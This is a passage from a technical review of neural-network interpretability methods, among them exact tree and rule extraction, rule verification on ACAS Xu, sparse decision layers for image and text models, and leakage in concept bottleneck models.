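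Chang and colleagues leave the network in control and use the tree only for proofs. They tested this on two simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. Converting each network to a tree took less than a minute. Using the tree instead of the network made proofs that advanced through time in short stages up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole. Proving a property of a whole run at once remained difficult. One MountainCar controller had a single inner unit and became a three-leaf tree that anyone could read. Even so, the solver needed more than 60,000 seconds once the run exceeded 64 time steps, because the controller acts again at every step and the possibilities multiply. With the original network, it reached that limit after 38 steps.

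Researchers at TU Dortmund have developed a similar structure whose leaves hold formulas instead of decisions. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) illustrates it with the function |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. The structure checks whether *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then uses the formula *x*₁ − *x*₂ if it is and *x*₂ − *x*₁ if it isn't. It also merges identical subtrees. According to *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023), removing paths that no input can follow makes the tree smaller without changing the function.

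The doctoral thesis *Towards formal explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) uses trees of this kind to draw two-dimensional slices through a network's decision boundaries. For a collision-avoidance network, an engineer could fix the speeds and the intruder's heading, then map the advisory for every position. The map would be exact but would cover only those speeds and that heading.

### Why exact rules become unreadable

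A network with *n* ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, but most of these are geometrically impossible. Each unit in the first layer divides the five-dimensional input space along one flat boundary, and 50 such cuts make at most about 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can cut every piece again in the same way, so six layers make at most roughly 10³⁸ pieces.

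Chang and colleagues give a general bound of this form. For *n* inputs, inner layers of widths *w*₁ to *w*ₖ and *m* outputs, the number of nodes in the tree grows no faster than

$$2^m \prod_{l=1}^{k} \frac{w_l^{\,n}}{n!}$$

They describe the conversion as "computationally practical" because this bound is polynomial in layer width. But the number of inputs is in the exponent, and every extra layer multiplies the total. The effect of more inputs appeared in their experiments, where trees for CartPole, which has four inputs, grew faster than trees for MountainCar, which has two. The bound is a worst case, and a trained network may have far fewer regions, but even a tree with a few thousand leaves is too long to read.

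Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, give actual counts. Their method extracts an exact rule list from networks whose inputs are all categories, such as colour or marital status. In their worked example, a network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). One unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(4\,\text{red} + \text{yellow} + \text{small} + 2\,\text{medium} + 2\,\text{big} - 5)$$

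where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The sum for a yellow tomato is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so the unit is off for all of them. For a red tomato it is on only if the size is medium or big. The network's other inner unit behaves the same way, and combining the two gives the exact rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and not small. NN2Rules does this layer by layer. For each unit it lists the combinations of categories that switch the unit on, along with the linear formula that then applies, and it merges these lists to obtain those of the next layer.

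Lal and Mithal applied the method to networks with only nine hidden units. The full list of rules has 100% fidelity by construction. They then kept only the rules that at least one training example satisfied, and compared this shorter list with a simplified version of TREPAN that generates no new inputs.

| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Kept rules, on network's errors | TREPAN, on network's errors |
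|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Car ratings | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

For adult income, the exact list of rules is seven times longer than a list of the 1,793 distinct cases with a positive label in the training data, but it covers every possible input, not just those cases. It is this long partly because the algorithm always considers the inputs in the same order, which splits some natural rules into several narrower ones.

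Shortening the list can also remove the rules that matter most for finding faults. In the nursery data, dropping 38 of the 280 rules left overall fidelity at 98.5%, but the remaining rules matched the network on barely half of its mistakes. A network is more likely to go wrong on unusual inputs, and the rules for those inputs are the ones that no training example satisfies. The samples are small, though, and the percentages for car ratings are consistent with as few as 13 errors in the test set.

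### Exact conversion of other models

Tree ensembles, such as random forests, combine the votes of many decision trees. They are often more accurate than one tree but much harder to read. Vidal and Ferry describe *born-again trees*, a method from 2020 that replaces an ensemble with one tree that gives the same output on every input. A method from 2025 looks for a smaller ensemble that behaves identically. It proposes a reduced set of trees, searches for an input on which the reduced and full ensembles disagree, adds that input to its constraints and tries again. When the search proves that no such input exists, the fidelity gap between the two ensembles is zero. More recent versions require the ensembles to agree only on plausible inputs, which lets them remove more trees. An engineer who has used a forest as a surrogate for a neural network could compress the forest this way without losing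 any more fidelity, but the gap between the forest and the network would remain.

Another option is to simplify the network before converting it. In a *binarised* network, every input and every unit's output is 0 or 1, so the whole network is a logical function. Engineers can compile it into a *binary decision diagram*, the structure that Boniol and colleagues use to compress the ACAS Xu tables. Like a tree, the diagram is a series of yes/no tests in a fixed order, but paths that continue identically share nodes. Once the diagram is built, software can quickly check, for example, whether a given input ever affects the decision.

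Building the diagram is the bottleneck. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (2025), Brassart and Simon timed this compilation for networks with a single inner layer of ten units. It took 0.018 seconds with 5 inputs, 3.5 seconds with 15, and 2,693 seconds (about 45 minutes) with 25. Going from 20 to 25 inputs multiplied the time by 26.

Brassart and Simon therefore compile only part of the system. They train several small networks alongside a large one, and the combined system outputs "yes" if any of them does. A "yes" from a small network comes with an exact diagram, and only the remaining cases depend on the large network. In some tests the small networks settled more than 94% of decisions. So far the method explains only positive decisions, and the large network can't correct a small network's wrong "yes". In a preliminary test on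 diabetes data, the small networks in one of the two best-performing set-ups wrongly output "yes" in 27% of negative cases.

### How hard it is to check a rule

If deriving every rule takes too much computation, an engineer could guess a few useful ones and check each against the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) analyses how hard this checking is. In that analysis, a rule holds only if it has no exceptions.

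One counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network, is enough to refute a rule, but proving a rule requires ruling out every possible counterexample. Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule holds is *co-NP-complete* for both ReLU networks and networks with yes/no inputs. All known algorithms can require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a fast general method would prove that P equals NP.

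In the proof, Wurm takes any formula built from yes/no variables and constructs a ReLU network whose output can reach 1, for inputs between 0 and 1, exactly when the formula has a solution. The rule "the output always stays below 1" then holds only if the formula has no solution, so a fast method for checking rules would also quickly determine whether any such formula has a solution. Checking is hard because there may be exponentially many activation patterns to try, although for any one pattern a linear program quickly finds a counterexample or shows that there is none. This is a worst-case result, and a particular rule about a particular network may still be easy to check.

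Another of Wurm's theorems concerns rules that assign outputs to fixed ranges, such as "the score is above 5". A finite set of these rules can determine a ReLU network's exact output for every input only if the network is constant. A continuously varying score can always change slightly without breaking any of the rules. The theorem is compatible with the braking example because such rules can still determine a decision, which takes only a few values. The exact braking rule determines whether the vehicle brakes but not whether the score is 6 or 7. An exact tree that also reproduces the score needs formulas at its leaves.

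### Prophecy: guess from data, then prove

Prophecy, the tool built on Gopinath and colleagues' 2019 paper, runs many inputs through the network and records which units in one chosen layer are on, along with the output. It then fits a decision tree to these records, with questions such as "is unit 12 on?". Each path to a leaf where all the examples have the same output becomes a candidate rule, which Prophecy passes to a solver.

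In the braking network, one candidate rule might be "if the speed unit is off, the vehicle does not brake". A solver would prove this rule, because the score can't be above zero when the speed unit is off. Another might be "if the speed unit is on and the distance unit is off, the vehicle brakes". This rule could hold for every case in a small sample, but it fails between 10 and 12.5 m/s, and the solver would return a counterexample such as a speed of 11 m/s and a distance of 20 m. The original method used only on/off conditions. Gopinath and colleagues' 2025 version also allows thresholds, so it could express the corrected rule, which requires the speed unit's output to be above 2.5.

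When a proof fails, the original method adds conditions to the rule. It first fixes the state of any other units in the layer that were in the same state for all the supporting examples. If that isn't enough, it fixes every unit in the layer to match a single example, and if the proof still fails, it discards the rule. The 2025 version, as a last step, narrows the rule to one known input, for which the proof always succeeds. A "proved" rule may therefore cover a large region or a single input, so readers need to know how much it covers.

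#### Results on ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs. Learning took about four and a half minutes and produced 25 patterns. One pattern in the fifth layer, for "clear of conflict", covered more than a quarter of the inputs (109,417). The solver Reluplex proved a stricter version of this pattern within five minutes, but that version fixed the state of 48 of the layer's 50 units. Because none of these units has a name or a known meaning, a pilot could not interpret the proved rule.

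To get rules about distances and angles, Gopinath and colleagues split the pattern into regions of the input space by also fixing the units in the earlier layers. They proved 3,600 of these rules, taking about a minute each. Together, the rules covered 5,532 of the sampled inputs, about one and a half inputs per rule.

Each region has slanted sides, so they used linear programming to fit a box inside it, with a simple range for each input. In one box, the network should output "clear of conflict" if:

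- the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away
- its angle from the drone's direction of flight is between 96 and 144 degrees
- its heading relative to the drone's is −162 degrees
- the drone is flying at 414 to 507 feet per second
- the intruder is flying at 300 feet per second.

This rule is easy to read, and experts on the system confirmed the rules they reviewed. But it allows only one heading and one speed for the intruder, so it doesn't cover an intruder at 301 feet per second. Some of the boxes also came from patterns that Reluplex did not prove within 12 hours, so the experts' judgement is the main evidence for those boxes.

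In another experiment, the researchers looked for inputs that don't affect the output. They found that when the intruder is 48,608 feet directly behind the drone, with a relative heading of −162 degrees, the network outputs "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. The experts said this was valid and that they hadn't known it before.

The unreadable patterns were useful for proofs. To prove that every input in region *A* leads to output *B*, an engineer can use a pattern σ in the fifth layer and prove two easier claims, that every input in *A* produces σ and that σ always leads to *B*. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties that require "clear of conflict" in specified regions. Splitting the proof cut the time for the first from 31 minutes to 7. In the other two cases, the pattern didn't cover the whole region, so the researchers divided the work into many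 smaller proofs and ran them as parallel jobs. A direct proof of the second property hadn't finished after 12 hours. With the split, one part took about an hour, and no job in the other took more than 2 hours 10 minutes. The third property took 5 hours to prove directly. With the split, one part took 6 minutes, and no job in the other took more than an hour and a half. Some of the time saved in these two cases came from using more computing power at once.

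#### Larger networks

In the 2025 version, which uses a newer solver called Marabou, Gopinath and colleagues examined a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5, covering 4,332 training images, in 15 seconds. For a rule for the digit 2, it proved that the network wouldn't confuse the covered images with any digit from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

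The researchers also applied the rule-learning step, without proofs, to CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They tried to predict from 263,168 internal values whether CLIP would correctly tell a car from a truck. The best rule for "correct" was right every time on the training images and 67% of the time on new ones. However, the reported figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, so calling every image "correct" would have done equally well. With so many internal values and only a few hundred images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that fit the examples by chance, and without a solver, only new data can expose them.

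## What does a sparse decision layer reveal?

Exact rules for a whole network soon become too long to read. But the decision layer has no units that switch on and off, so only its size makes it hard to read. In ResNet-50, the image network that Wong and colleagues used for ImageNet, this layer has about 2 million weights. Their sparse version keeps about 1% of them, or roughly 20 per category.

### Refitting the last layer

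To refit the decision layer while the features stay frozen, Wong and colleagues use the *elastic net*, a standard method from statistics. For a single numerical output, it solves

$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x_i^{T}\beta+\beta_0-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\Big[\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2\Big]$$

Here *x*ᵢ holds the features of example *i*, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer, β holds the weights and β₀ is a constant. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the absolute values and the squares of the weights. When the answer is a category, a measure of classification error replaces the squared error.

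The penalty on absolute values produces the zeros. At each step, the solver moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets any weight that would cross zero to zero. If the amount is 0.05, a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.22 and a weight of 0.03 becomes exactly zero. The squared penalty shrinks weights in proportion to their size, so on its own it would make them small without removing them.

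The squared penalty helps when features duplicate each other. Suppose two identical features need a combined weight of 1. The absolute penalty is the same whether one feature has all the weight or each has half, so with that penalty alone the choice would be arbitrary. The squares add up to 1 if one feature has all the weight but only 0.5 if they share it equally, so the elastic net keeps both features visible to a reader.

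Wong and colleagues start with a λ so high that every weight is zero, then lower it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This produces a series of layers, from empty to nearly dense, called the *regularisation path*. An engineer can then choose any layer on the path. Wong and colleagues generally chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. Their solver computes the whole path for ImageNet in about six hours.

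For the standard ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 74.03% with the dense layer to 72.24% with the sparse one. The drop was larger on Places-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%.

### Why not just read the largest weights?

Keeping the dense layer and looking only at its largest weights would be simpler. Wong and colleagues tested this approach by measuring accuracy with only the top features for each class (ten for images, five for text), and then with only the remaining features.

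| Task | Layer | All features | Top features only | Remaining features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Places-10 | dense | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% |
| Places-10 | sparse | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Film reviews | dense | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% |
| Film reviews | sparse | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |

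The film-review network classifies reviews as positive or negative, so guessing would score 50%. With only the five features that have the largest weights, the dense layer scores barely above 50%, and with only the remaining features it does almost as well as with the full set. Someone who read only the dense layer's largest weights would therefore learn almost nothing about how the network classifies reviews. The sparse layer's decisions depend entirely on its top five features.

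Places-10 is an exception to the general pattern. The dense layer's top ten features are enough for full accuracy on this dataset, but the network does nearly as well without them, so a list of those ten would describe only one of at least two sufficient sets.

### Can people predict the model's output?

Wong and colleagues also tested simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output from its explanation. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw pictures of five features that the model uses for an unnamed category, along with their weights. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that category, even if the photograph showed something else.

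Participants chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer. Guessing would give 33.3%. Participants still did better with the sparse layer when the correct photograph came from a different category (57.3% against 30.6%), so they weren't succeeding only by recognising the object.

However, the study used a different network from the one with 72.24% accuracy. Wong and colleagues chose a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, because pictures of such a network's features are easier to interpret. Its sparse version was 57.65% accurate and used about 39 features per category, so participants saw only about an eighth of those features. The three photographs also came from well-separated probability bands. Even in this favourable setting, participants were wrong more than a third of the time.

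### Finding faults

The most striking faults appeared in two language models that label online comments as toxic or not. Researchers had already found that one of them, Toxic-BERT, treats mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. Its developers trained the other, Debiased-BERT, to reduce this bias.

Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to each model and used LIME to find the words that most strongly activate each feature. In Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words shown for the features that indicate toxicity. The training of Debiased-BERT reversed this bias instead of removing it. Such words were no longer prominent among the features that indicate toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words for features that indicate a comment is *not* toxic.

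To check this, the researchers took comments that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had correctly labelled toxic and added the word "christianity" to the end. This changed the label to non-toxic for 74.4% of the comments. In the three examples they print, the toxicity score fell only from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, so some of the label changes reflect small shifts across the 0.5 threshold.

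The dense version of Debiased-BERT labelled 62.2% of the same extended comments as non-toxic. This suggests that it has the same fault, although it may have labelled some of those comments non-toxic before the addition. Given the two percentages, the dense and sparse versions must have labelled at least 12.2% of the extended comments differently.

A sparse layer can also help explain individual errors. Setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's mistakes. When Wong and colleagues ran a similar analysis on the attack-resistant network, participants said that the feature most responsible for the wrong answer matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In one case, the feature responded to red tips, which the model associated with maracas. A developer could then add photographs of maracas without red tips to the training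 data.

Only some of the sparse model's faults carried over to the dense model. Editing a chain-link fence into photographs made the sparse model label them "ballplayer", and adding water produced "snorkel", but these edits changed the dense model's output only in some cases. Word swaps chosen using the features to reverse a film review's label worked 73.1% of the time on the sparse model and 52.2% on the dense one. A fault in the sparse model is a useful lead for testing the dense model, but isn't enough evidence on its own that the dense model shares it.

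### Retraining the features

Twenty features per category are still a lot to read. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) aim for five, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can consider seven things at once, plus or minus two. With frozen features, a limit of five reduces ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% for their dense ResNet-50 to 58.0%.

They recover most of this loss by letting the features adapt. Their SLDD-Model (Sparse Low-Dimensional Decision model) begins as a dense network. The method selects 50 of its 2,048 features, uses Wong and colleagues' solver to connect each class to an average of five, and then retrains the earlier layers with those connections fixed. On CUB-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, retraining raised accuracy from 81.7% to 84.0%, compared with 86.6% for the dense network.

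Five features are of little use if they all respond to the same thing, so the initial training includes a *feature diversity loss*. For each location in the image, the loss takes the strongest response among the features, weighted by their importance to the predicted class, and training rewards a high total over all locations. If two equally important features each respond at a single point, the total is one unit when both respond to the bird's beak and two when one responds to the beak and the other to the tail.

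Limiting the layer to 50 features lowers its ImageNet accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 76.7% when all 2,048 are available and each class uses five. The higher figure slightly exceeds the dense network's accuracy. But when many features are available, each can specialise in a single class, and it isn't useful to explain the output "Doberman" by saying that the Doberman feature is active. With 50 features and 1,000 classes, each feature has to serve many classes, so it tends to represent something more general, such as a shape or a colour.

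In Q-SENN (Quantized Self-Explaining Neural Network), Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) also simplify the weights. They keep the largest weights, usually an average of five per class, and give them all the same size, so a feature counts for a class, against it or not at all. They then retrain the features, recompute the connections and repeat both steps. Connections based on coincidences in the training data tend to drop out during this process.

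TravelingBirds is a version of the bird dataset in which each species has a typical background during training but not in the test. The dense network classified only 39.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 67.3% for Q-SENN. This is an advantage if Q-SENN is the model in use, but anyone who used Q-SENN to explain the dense network would badly underestimate how much that network relies on backgrounds.

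The Q-SENN paper also reports "Fidelity", which there means that the features preserve relevant information about the input. Norrenbrock and colleagues measure it as accuracy rather than agreement with the original network.

### Choosing features by optimisation

The solver behind SLDD-Model and Q-SENN adjusts weights step by step and may settle on a poor combination of features. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, choose the features and their connections together. Their Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) uses two sets of yes/no variables. The variable *s*<sub>d</sub> is 1 if the model keeps feature *d*, and *w*<sub>cd</sub> is 1 if class *c* uses it. The program solves

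$$\max_{W,\,s}\;\sum_{c,d}a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d\;-\;\sum_{d,d'}r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'}\;+\;\sum_d b_d\,s_d$$

The number *a*<sub>cd</sub> is the correlation between a feature's activation and the presence of the class, so the first sum favours informative connections. The second sum penalises keeping features that correlate with the same classes. The third favours features that respond to a small part of the image. The solution must also satisfy three constraints:

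$$\sum_d s_d=50,\qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\,s_d=5\ \text{ for every } c,\qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\,w_{c'd}\,s_d<5\ \text{ for every } c\neq c'$$

The model keeps 50 features. Each class uses exactly five of them, and no two classes use the same five. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50, which is more than enough for 1,000 classes.

An invented example with two classes shows how the selection works. The program must keep three of four features and assign two to each class. The numbers are correlations, and the names are only for convenience.

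| Class | Legs | Face | Wheel | Helmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Cyclist | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If we consider only the first sum, the best choice is to keep legs, face and wheel. "Pedestrian" then uses legs and face, which gives 1.1, and "cyclist" uses legs and wheel, which gives 1.2. The total is 2.3, higher than for any other choice. For example, dropping the wheel instead of the helmet would give 2.1.

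QPM then adds up the activations of each class's features, with no weights or constants, and outputs the class with the highest total. In the example, the legs feature contributes equally to both classes and cancels out, so the model outputs "cyclist" if the wheel feature is more active than the face feature, and "pedestrian" otherwise. This rule shows how the model could fail, since it may classify a cyclist as a pedestrian when a parked car hides the wheels.

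A QPM trained on ImageNet represents Rottweilers and Dobermans with four shared features and one that differs, located on the head. When a photograph didn't show a Doberman's head, the model labelled the dog a Rottweiler. The explanation made this error predictable, but the connections between features and classes don't show what each feature responds to.

Solving the full program exactly would take too long, so Norrenbrock and colleagues start without requiring that every class use five features and that no two classes use the same set. They then add these requirements back for the classes that violate them. This takes roughly 11 hours for ImageNet and brings the objective within 1% of the best possible value. Finally, they retrain the features with the connections fixed.

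### Prediction sets

Simple comparisons like the one between Rottweilers and Dobermans are rare in QPM because few pairs of classes share four features. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that makes the most similar pairs share four features. On average, each class then has one other class that differs from it by a single feature.

CHiQPM (Calibrated Hierarchical QPM) can also output several classes when the evidence is unclear. It ranks the features of the most likely class by how active they are. The classes that share its strongest feature form a large group, those that also share the second strongest form a smaller one, and so on. One example is a photograph of a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is barely visible. The two strongest features narrow the possibilities to a few black birds, but the feature for a red eye is almost inactive. The model therefore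 outputs a set of black birds, including the right one, instead of a single class.

*Conformal prediction* determines how large the set should be. The researchers set aside images with known labels and score how poorly each image's true class fits the model's evidence. For a target error rate of 5%, they find the threshold that 95% of these scores don't exceed. On a new image, the model outputs every class whose score is within the threshold. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set includes the true class with at least 95% probability.

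CHiQPM needs larger sets to reach higher targets. For bird species, its sets averaged 1.22 species at an 88% target and 9.05 at a 95% target. At 95%, the sets from THR, a standard method that doesn't follow the features, averaged 2.41 species, and those from APS, another standard method, averaged 11.3. On ImageNet with an 85% target, the averages were 4.58 classes for CHiQPM, 1.87 for THR and 26.8 for APS. CHiQPM's sets contain more similar classes and are easier to explain, but they give an operator more possibilities to consider than THR's do.

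The guarantee also holds only on average, so one difficult class can have many more errors if others have fewer. It no longer holds if conditions change, for example if a camera calibrated in clear weather is used in fog.

### Sparse layers on a general-purpose image model

Retraining a whole network for each task takes a lot of computing time. Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, instead leave a large general-purpose image model, DINOv2, unchanged. They train a small network that turns DINOv2's output into new features, and add a QPM layer on top. Training took 6 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 40 seconds for a ResNet-50 version.

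DINO-QPM classified 88.3% of bird images correctly, compared with 87.9% for a standard linear layer on DINOv2 and 78.1% for its own dense version. Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much of the activation behind each output falls on the bird or its immediate edge. The share was 95.0% for DINO-QPM and 32.7% for the dense version. An engineer who studied only the sparse model would conclude that the system responds mainly to the bird, but most of the activation in the dense model it came from falls elsewhere.

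### How much accuracy do sparse layers cost?

The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 show how much retraining matters:

| Model | Features retrained? | Features in use | Features per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% |
| Elastic net, limited to five | no | 1,627 | 5 | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | yes | 50 | 5 | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | yes | 50 | 5 | 74.3% |
| QPM | yes | 50 | 5 | 74.2% |
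| CHiQPM | yes | 50 | 5 | 75.3% |

Limiting the decision layer to five frozen features per class lowers accuracy by 18.1 percentage points. QPM recovers 16.2 of those points and CHiQPM recovers 17.3. An image classifier can therefore have a readable decision layer without losing much accuracy.

### Similar accuracy doesn't mean agreement

Each of these sparse models explains its own last step exactly, but it's a new model. In the SLDD-Model paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues write that "we directly train the more interpretable model", in contrast to an earlier method that imitates an existing network. Wong and colleagues' layer isn't strictly a surrogate either, because they fit it to the correct answers rather than to the dense network's outputs.

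Two models with almost the same accuracy can make very different decisions. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues' dense model is wrong on 25.97% of images and their sparse one on 27.76%. With these error rates, the models could disagree on as few as 1.79% of images, if the sparse model repeats every mistake of the dense one and adds some of its own, or on as many as 53.73%, if their errors never overlap.

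In general, if *a*<sub>N</sub> is the accuracy of the original network and *a*<sub>S</sub> that of the sparse model, then

$$|a_N-a_S|\;\le\;\Pr[S(x)\neq N(x)]\;\le\;(1-a_N)+(1-a_S)$$

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove the upper limit. The lower limit holds because a difference in accuracy can only come from inputs on which one model is right and the other wrong. Applying both limits to the published accuracies gives wide ranges:

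| Dense model compared with | Dataset | Accuracies (dense, sparse) | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues' sparse layer | ImageNet | 74.03%, 72.24% | 1.79% to 53.73% |
| QPM | ImageNet | 76.1%, 74.2% | 1.9% to 49.7% |
| CHiQPM | ImageNet | 76.1%, 75.3% | 0.8% to 48.6% |
| DINO-QPM | Birds | 78.1%, 88.3% | 10.2% to 33.6% |
| Q-SENN | TravelingBirds | 39.4%, 67.3% | 27.9% to 93.3% |

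The true figure for Wong and colleagues' pair is probably far below the maximum, because both layers use the same features and are likely to misclassify the same images. But it's unlikely to be as low as 1.79%, since much smaller changes to a network alter more decisions than that. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examines vision models after conversion to 8-bit numbers, which only rounds their values. The conversions that preserved accuracy still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports the same effect in compressed language models, where many individual answers changed even though most models kept their accuracy within 1%.

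Retraining adds another source of disagreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network several times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy was close to 91.7% each time, but two runs disagreed on about 8% of images. Even with the same starting weights and order of training data, runs on graphics processors disagreed on 3.7%, because these processors don't perform calculations identically each time.

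Wong and colleagues don't report how often their dense and sparse models agree. The main comparisons in the papers on SLDD-Model, Q-SENN, QPM, CHiQPM and DINO-QPM list accuracy and measures of interpretability, but not agreement with the dense network. CHiQPM's guarantee doesn't cover this agreement either, because it concerns the true class rather than the dense network's output.

An engineer could easily measure agreement by running both models on the same images and counting how often their outputs differ, which requires no labels. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the margin of error would be less than half a percentage point. Researchers already make this kind of comparison for language models. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaces an inner layer with a sparse one, runs the original and modified models on the same 512 snippets of text, and counts how many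 of their continuations are identical.

An engineer who needs to explain a dense network already in service could also fit the sparse layer to that network's outputs instead of the correct answers, which would make the layer a true surrogate. This is possible because the elastic net works with any target.

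## How do sparse features become rules in words?

A sparse decision layer can show that five features decide an output, but the features have no names. QPM's features, for example, are only numbered until somebody looks at what activates them and guesses a meaning. A rule for a driver or a doctor needs words, and each word has to match the feature behind it. Engineers can choose the words first and train features to fit them, or train the features first and look for words afterwards.

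### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and a final layer computes the output from these concepts alone. If that layer is sparse, each class has a short list of named conditions. Users can also change the output by correcting a concept that the network got wrong, as Park (2026) explains in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*.

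A *hard* bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept, while a *soft* bottleneck passes on a probability, such as 0.83. The exact probability can carry information unrelated to the named concept, which researchers call *leakage*.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a network to score the remaining images on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. Because the true concept labels were the same for every image, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

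The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. In a hypothetical example, a 9 might score 0.01 and a 0 might score 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but the second network can distinguish them. This leakage occurs even though the network that produced the scores was not trained to separate odd from even digits, so training the two parts separately doesn't prevent it.

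Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the correct output was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck included only two of these concepts. A network given the true labels for those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The soft bottleneck, with both parts trained together, reached 0.999 because its two scores also contained information about the third concept. Rules read from this model would omit that third concept, even though the model's decisions depended on it.

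High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concept names mean anything. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) cites a 2023 finding that replacing the concepts with random words can give similar accuracy. Park tested this directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a fish might have the labels of a lorry. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. One model that takes its concept scores from CLIP instead of human labels still classified 65.3% of images correctly, about as many as without the shuffling.

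### Can leakage be prevented?

Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of the hidden information. In Park's shuffling test, the hard bottleneck's accuracy fell to 1%, as it should. But rounding also discards useful information, and this model was only 62.0% accurate with the correct labels.

Park's own model keeps the yes/no concepts but also learns which ones tend to occur together. In one of Park's illustrations, three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, compared with one in four without. The model represents this with a hidden category, "dressed up", that makes both more likely. If a user corrects "earrings" to yes, the model raises the probability of "dressed up" and therefore of "necklace". The model reached 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with correct labels and 1% with shuffled ones, so leakage wasn't necessary for good accuracy on this dataset.

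Other remedies limit how much information the concepts can carry. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty on the information that concepts contain about the image, while preserving their information about the answer. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) spreads the concepts over a hierarchy of smaller decisions. Random concepts can separate the classes in a single bottleneck once there are roughly as many of them as dimensions in the image representation, but a hierarchy of *m* decisions requires about *m* times as many random concepts.

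A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts explain its output. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one architecture scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for bird species, a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a version with 500 additional unnamed units. Training penalized the larger version for wrong answers when all the concepts had their true values, so correcting concepts still improved its output. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species belonged to the same concepts as in the model without leakage.

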